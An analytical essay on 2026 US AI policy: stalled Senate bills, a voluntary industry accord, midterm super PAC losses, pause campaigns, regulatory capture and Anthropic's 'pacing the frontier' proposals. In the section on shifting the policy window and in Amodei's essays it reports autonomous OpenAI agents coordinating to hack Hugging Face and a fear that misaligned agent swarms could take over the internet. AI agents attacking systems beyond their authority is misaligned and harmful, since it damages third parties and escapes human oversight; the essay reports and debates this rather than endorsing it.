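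Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A draft by Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By September 29 the Cruz–Klobuchar talks had stalled, and both senators ruled out committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

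The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to test them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some companies were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord, it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

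Trump held the meeting partly to address public fears about AI, so campaigners could count the accord as a small gain from public pressure. But Republican leaders could also point to it instead of passing a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles that day and did not commit to any legislation. Trump said he would "never stifle" AI and rejected calls for any guardrails. At least in his case, this supports the lesson some advocates drew from SB 1047, since he was no more willing to accept a moderate law than a pause.

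Party leaders were now moving apart, much as Cowen and Elmore had feared. The Associated Press reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that Democrats were pressing for stronger action while Trump led the opposition to it. But Hawley and Kennedy were sponsoring safety bills, and Sanders spoke at the same AI conference as the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Voters in the two parties still held similar views about the speed of AI development.

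### The midterms

AI companies had a strong incentive to make politicians fear regulating them. The crypto and AI industries backed super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, which spent $250 million on the November midterms. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. It had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. White noted in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the groups were undefeated in safe seats, where their money made little difference.

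Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the super PACs' largest general-election bet lost in that state, as did most of the Republicans they supported. Public First, which opposes the super PACs on regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In late October, Sledge (2026) had reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

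These results should make politicians less afraid of industry money, which would help the case for audits as much as the case for a pause. They are weaker evidence about what voters want. Democrats won control of Congress, so a group that backed Republicans in close races would have lost many of them whatever voters thought of AI. The spending totals also mix AI money with crypto money. Chow found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger about data centers helped Democrats in key races, but the vote counts can't confirm Krueger's view that voters wanted a pause on AI itself.

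### Did campaigners move the window?

The range of acceptable policy widened during 2026. In March, most of Congress dismissed a moratorium. By mid-September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was saying that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without losing the AI race, and possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans.

Politicians also had new reasons to worry about AI itself. In May the Center for AI Safety linked Washington's new attention to the release of two powerful models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*). Then OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By early August OpenAI was explaining how the agents had coordinated, and reports of more hacks by AI agents were emerging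 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September AI company employees publicly voiced fears about their own products, and several chief executives called for more oversight.

Politicians mostly cited these events. When Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their evaluation bill, they wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over its system's attack on another AI company. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several new bipartisan efforts appeared within about a week of the employees' warnings, and that the warnings also revived older proposals. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

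The timing supports the same conclusion. If the moratorium bill had made moderate measures look reasonable, we might expect moderates to have gained support in the spring. The surge came months later, after the hacks and the employees' warnings. The evaluation bill was already a year old by then. It shows the value of having a proposal ready when a crisis arrives, as the campaigners themselves argue, but it was a moderate proposal.

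Still, politicians' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what persuaded them. A senator looks better responding to a cyberattack than to protesters. The senator also might never have connected a cyberattack with extinction if campaigners had not spent years making the argument. Campaigners may also have influenced the company employees who spoke out.

Advocacy probably did more to shape the boldest proposals than to create the demand for action. Sanders proposed a moratorium in March, before the summer's hacks, so they can't explain it. They also don't readily explain a permanent ban on superintelligence, since the obvious response to a cyberattack is stricter security rules. The Future of Life Institute had been gathering signatures for a superintelligence ban since 2025, and by September Sanders had put a stricter version into a bill. This is decent evidence that campaigners can get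 a radical idea into Congress. There is no comparable evidence that they made Warner's bill, or any other moderate measure, more likely to pass.

There is also little evidence of backlash. Opponents did cite the race with China as a reason to oppose the moratorium in March, and Cruz cited it again in September against Warner's much milder bill. They would probably have made the same argument even if nobody had proposed a pause.

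### Whether countries could agree to stop

An effective pause would need other countries to join, above all China. Governments might agree out of self-interest, without trusting each other's motives, if they feared losing control of AI more than losing the race.

A government that is ahead in the AI race has less reason to accept a moratorium, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a government values winning the race at +100, losing it at −50, a catastrophe at −1,000 and a reliable moratorium at 0. If it has an even chance of winning, a race without catastrophe is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the probability of catastrophe is p, racing is worth 25(1 − p) − 1,000p, which falls below zero once p exceeds about 2.4 percent, and the government would then prefer the moratorium. If its chance of winning is 90 percent, a race without catastrophe is worth 85, so it would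 keep racing until p reached about 7.8 percent.

The country in the lead is therefore harder to persuade. Trump gave almost this reasoning when he explained his reluctance to cooperate with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He had also called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, which implies that he puts its probability close to zero. A leader who thinks the risk is that low would not find any moratorium attractive, so convincing leaders of the danger could matter more than appealing to their goodwill.

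Dependence on AI makes restraint harder still. If the leading country would lose 50 units by stopping because its economy relied on AI, it would keep racing until p reached about 12.4 percent. The United States is already somewhat dependent. Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in data centers has sped up growth and lifted the stock market, and Leicht expects a moratorium to crash the AI market. This is a reason to campaign early, before stopping would do more economic harm, even if early campaigns are more likely to fail.

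The calculation assumes that everyone obeys the moratorium, which is a large assumption given Leicht's point about a single holdout. Trump claimed in September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI, but Trump was arguing against regulation at the time and is a poor guide to Chinese policy. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could help them manage the next attack by a rogue agent, but a moratorium would also need inspectors.

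## Company interests and the dispute with safety researchers at the labs

If a pause campaign alarms politicians but doesn't win a pause, they will pass something else or nothing, and AI companies will try to influence which. Some critics fear regulatory capture that benefits the largest companies. One reason is that a safety law can cost large and small companies similar amounts, which burdens the small ones more. If audits and paperwork cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on them, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20 percent. Leading companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so officials rely on them for advice. And a law that froze every developer at its current level would keep the leading company in the lead.

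### What companies have lobbied for

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for a 2024 conference on AI ethics, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They count a policy as captured only if industry influence brought it about and it harms the public interest.

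Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed whether companies might use regulation against their competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers had not yet made enough money to be worth protecting. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The second still holds for the leading companies, but not for a small company building something cheaper.

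In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. Companies set the agenda partly by publishing their own safety practices, which officials may then treat as the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require its existing practices so that competitors had to bear the same costs. Even so, most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the fights over AI bills.

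Lobbying since then has mostly fit the experts' fear of weak rules. Leading companies fought California's SB 1047, and the industry's super PACs spent heavily in the midterms. In a 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that six months earlier most of the industry was still trying to override all state AI laws with no apparent federal replacement.

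Anthropic, by contrast, was "ambivalent" about California's SB 1047, by Amodei's account, and supported a later California law, SB 53. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which should prevent the kind of burden in the example above. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that the threshold spares them higher compliance costs. The startups' experience matters more than the wording of the exemption, but a company that wanted to crush small rivals would have little reason to support exempting them.

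### Who gains from a pause, and who from pacing

A pause would stop the leading companies from building the products their investors are counting on, although they could probably keep selling their existing models. Whether they kept their lead would depend on the pause's design. The 2023 letter proposed a ceiling at GPT-4's level, so developers with weaker models could have kept improving them until they caught up. By Amodei's estimate, American frontier companies are now rarely more than a few months apart, so a year-long ceiling could eliminate the leader's advantage.

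Licensing and pacing are easier for a leading AI company to accept than a pause, because it can keep developing and selling new models. It also risks less by being careful if its rivals slow down too. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, so the companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

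A leading company would be expected to oppose a pause and accept pacing whether it acted from self-interest or from a sincere belief that AI is dangerous but manageable. We therefore can't infer its motive from its choice between the two policies.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the capture theory fails even for pacing. In *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he ridicules the idea that warning people your product might kill them is clever marketing. He notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all warned about AI before they had AI companies to promote. He also argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight. A scandal leads to a new agency, the public loses interest, and the industry keeps lobbying until the agency protects it. The US railroad regulator, for example, came to shield railroads from competition by trucks. Tabarrok places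 AI regulation at the early, public stage of that process, when business has the least power. He adds that if AI can replace a large share of human labor, companies would earn far more without regulation than with it.

This is a good answer to people who think the warnings are fake, but it is less reassuring about the laws that might follow. Tabarrok's own account implies that the industry could capture an AI regulator once the public stops watching. He also mentions that Philip Morris supported a 2009 tobacco law because it expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence the details. He calls this ordinary bargaining, but it is close to what many critics of the AI companies mean by capture.

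His argument can also be used to defend pause campaigns. If companies have the least influence when the public is paying attention, a loud campaign could make regulatory capture less likely even if it never wins a pause. The danger of capture would come later, when officials wrote the detailed rules and the protesters had moved on.

Open-source developers have a more specific complaint about safety tests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that the tests could hurt open models the way needlessly expensive approval rules would hurt generic drugs. Amodei replies that Anthropic wants stricter tests for the most advanced models than for the rest, and would slow only the best models while others catch up. That would help challengers until they reached the frontier, but less afterward, because developers can't withdraw a model's published weights (the numbers that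 determine how it behaves) if a test later finds a problem.

### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

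Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The OpenAI–Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Like the politicians who changed their minds, he did not cite public pressure as a reason.

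He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, and wrote that coordinated pacing would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is in tension with his claim on X that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". Both can be true if the leading labs keep their positions relative to one another while smaller companies gain on them, but a skeptic may reasonably ask which effect would be larger.

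Amodei (2026) wrote on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outside parties, and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

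The same outline would let the government block the training of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is very close to a conditional pause. Amodei therefore disagrees with campaigners partly about whether the halt should come now or when a model fails a test, and partly about whether AI companies should carry on in the meantime.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay very substantial in such a close race. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones.

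*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues, and better methods can make up for most of the lost time once training starts. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up as AI research became automated, the group expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the six-week delay, the most publicized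 measure, was the least useful for gaining time. Anthropic also wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment, which the estimate doesn't measure.

The delay may not have cost Anthropic much, either. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but they evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

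Dave Karpf had already argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nobody should rely on this kind of restraint. He accepts that Amodei means what he says but points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". His main objection is about enforcement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government can punish them if they don't. Without that threat, Karpf expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He argues that an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at the lab.

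In the one early test so far, METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic invited in, reported in the fall that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published the finding even though it was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. But investors might well have welcomed the news, so this test doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator wanted to stop a profitable release. Amodei's November essay also answers part of Karpf's objection by proposing to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

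A company writing rules for its own benefit would want them to replace stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. The strongest evidence against a capture motive is that Amodei rejects both, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticizes Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and thinks that complying with it should not shield a company from liability.

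Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Anthropic for speeding up the race. Amodei says the company sets an example that others copy, a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that other companies also copy its rush toward superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader defends staying in the race. The reader argues that if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and 60 percent when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

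The comparison leaves out how Anthropic affects everyone else. Suppose the company has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. Staying in then gives a total chance of ⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 60 ≈ 67 percent, against 60 percent if it quits, a gain of about seven points. If Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to lower both the 80 and 60 percent chances by more than seven points, it should quit. Nobody has measured that effect, and it is often the main thing people disagree about when they disagree about Anthropic.

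### Asking for less than you want

Some safety researchers would like AI development to stop but ask for something milder. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defended this approach in the 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that he would pause AI if it were up to him, but that people disagreed too much about the risk to form a broad coalition for an immediate halt. He favored responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and stops if it can't put the promised safeguards in place. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a policy because they don't expect it to stop anything soon. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

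Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called these policies "pauses done right" that year, because they state what would end a halt as well as what would start one. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, has defended working as a moderate on different grounds. He argues that people who ask a company for a small change have to understand the details, because the engineers they talk to will notice mistakes. Campaigners who address the public get less of that correction. But engineers at AI companies are poorly placed to correct a mistake they share, such as too much confidence in their employer.

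Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture attacked the moderates in a 2023 essay, *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*. They argued that people who privately want AI stopped but publicly ask for less mislead everyone else and make it harder to coordinate. If 40 of 100 experts want a halt but all 100 ask only for audits, a legislator will conclude that audits are enough. The 40 may not even discover one another, which is the reverse of what happens in a preference cascade.

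The accusation of dishonesty doesn't apply to Karnofsky, who stated his preference openly, or to Amodei, who says he opposes a pause. Lifland says plainly that the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, but also supports Amodei's more moderate proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and estimates how much time a waiting period would gain. Such openness may be harder for a researcher who depends on a company for a salary or access, but it largely removes the supposed need to choose between honesty and influence.

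The conditional approach has a worse record on commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's critics cite this decision. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy just when following it is about to become expensive. Karnofsky had presented such policies as a step toward regulation, so their defenders can argue that the real failure was the absence of regulation. But anyone who supported the policies as a substitute for a pause relied on a promise that lasted less than three years.

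### The employees' letter and the statement against Anthropic

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

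The letter's request was modest enough that people could sign without opposing their employers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter is poor evidence of a staff revolt. But some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Pause campaigners hope to create the same common knowledge with public statements, and the letter did so among the people building the technology with a much milder demand. The letter was also the source of the phrase that Amodei used two months later.

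On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety took a more confrontational approach with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

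The signers included Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos became a leading voice for faster AI development. They could agree because the statement criticizes a company without proposing a policy. People who want a halt can object to the weakened pledges, while those who want less regulation can object to the lobbying. This coalition is broader than a demand for a pause could attract, but it would probably split over the first proposed bill.

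Amodei's second essay, published twelve days after the statement, addresses several of these charges, though he may not have meant it as a reply. He denies that Anthropic's strategy is simply to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He and his critics therefore agree that Anthropic's success speeds up the race, but disagree about whether its influence on other companies makes up for that.
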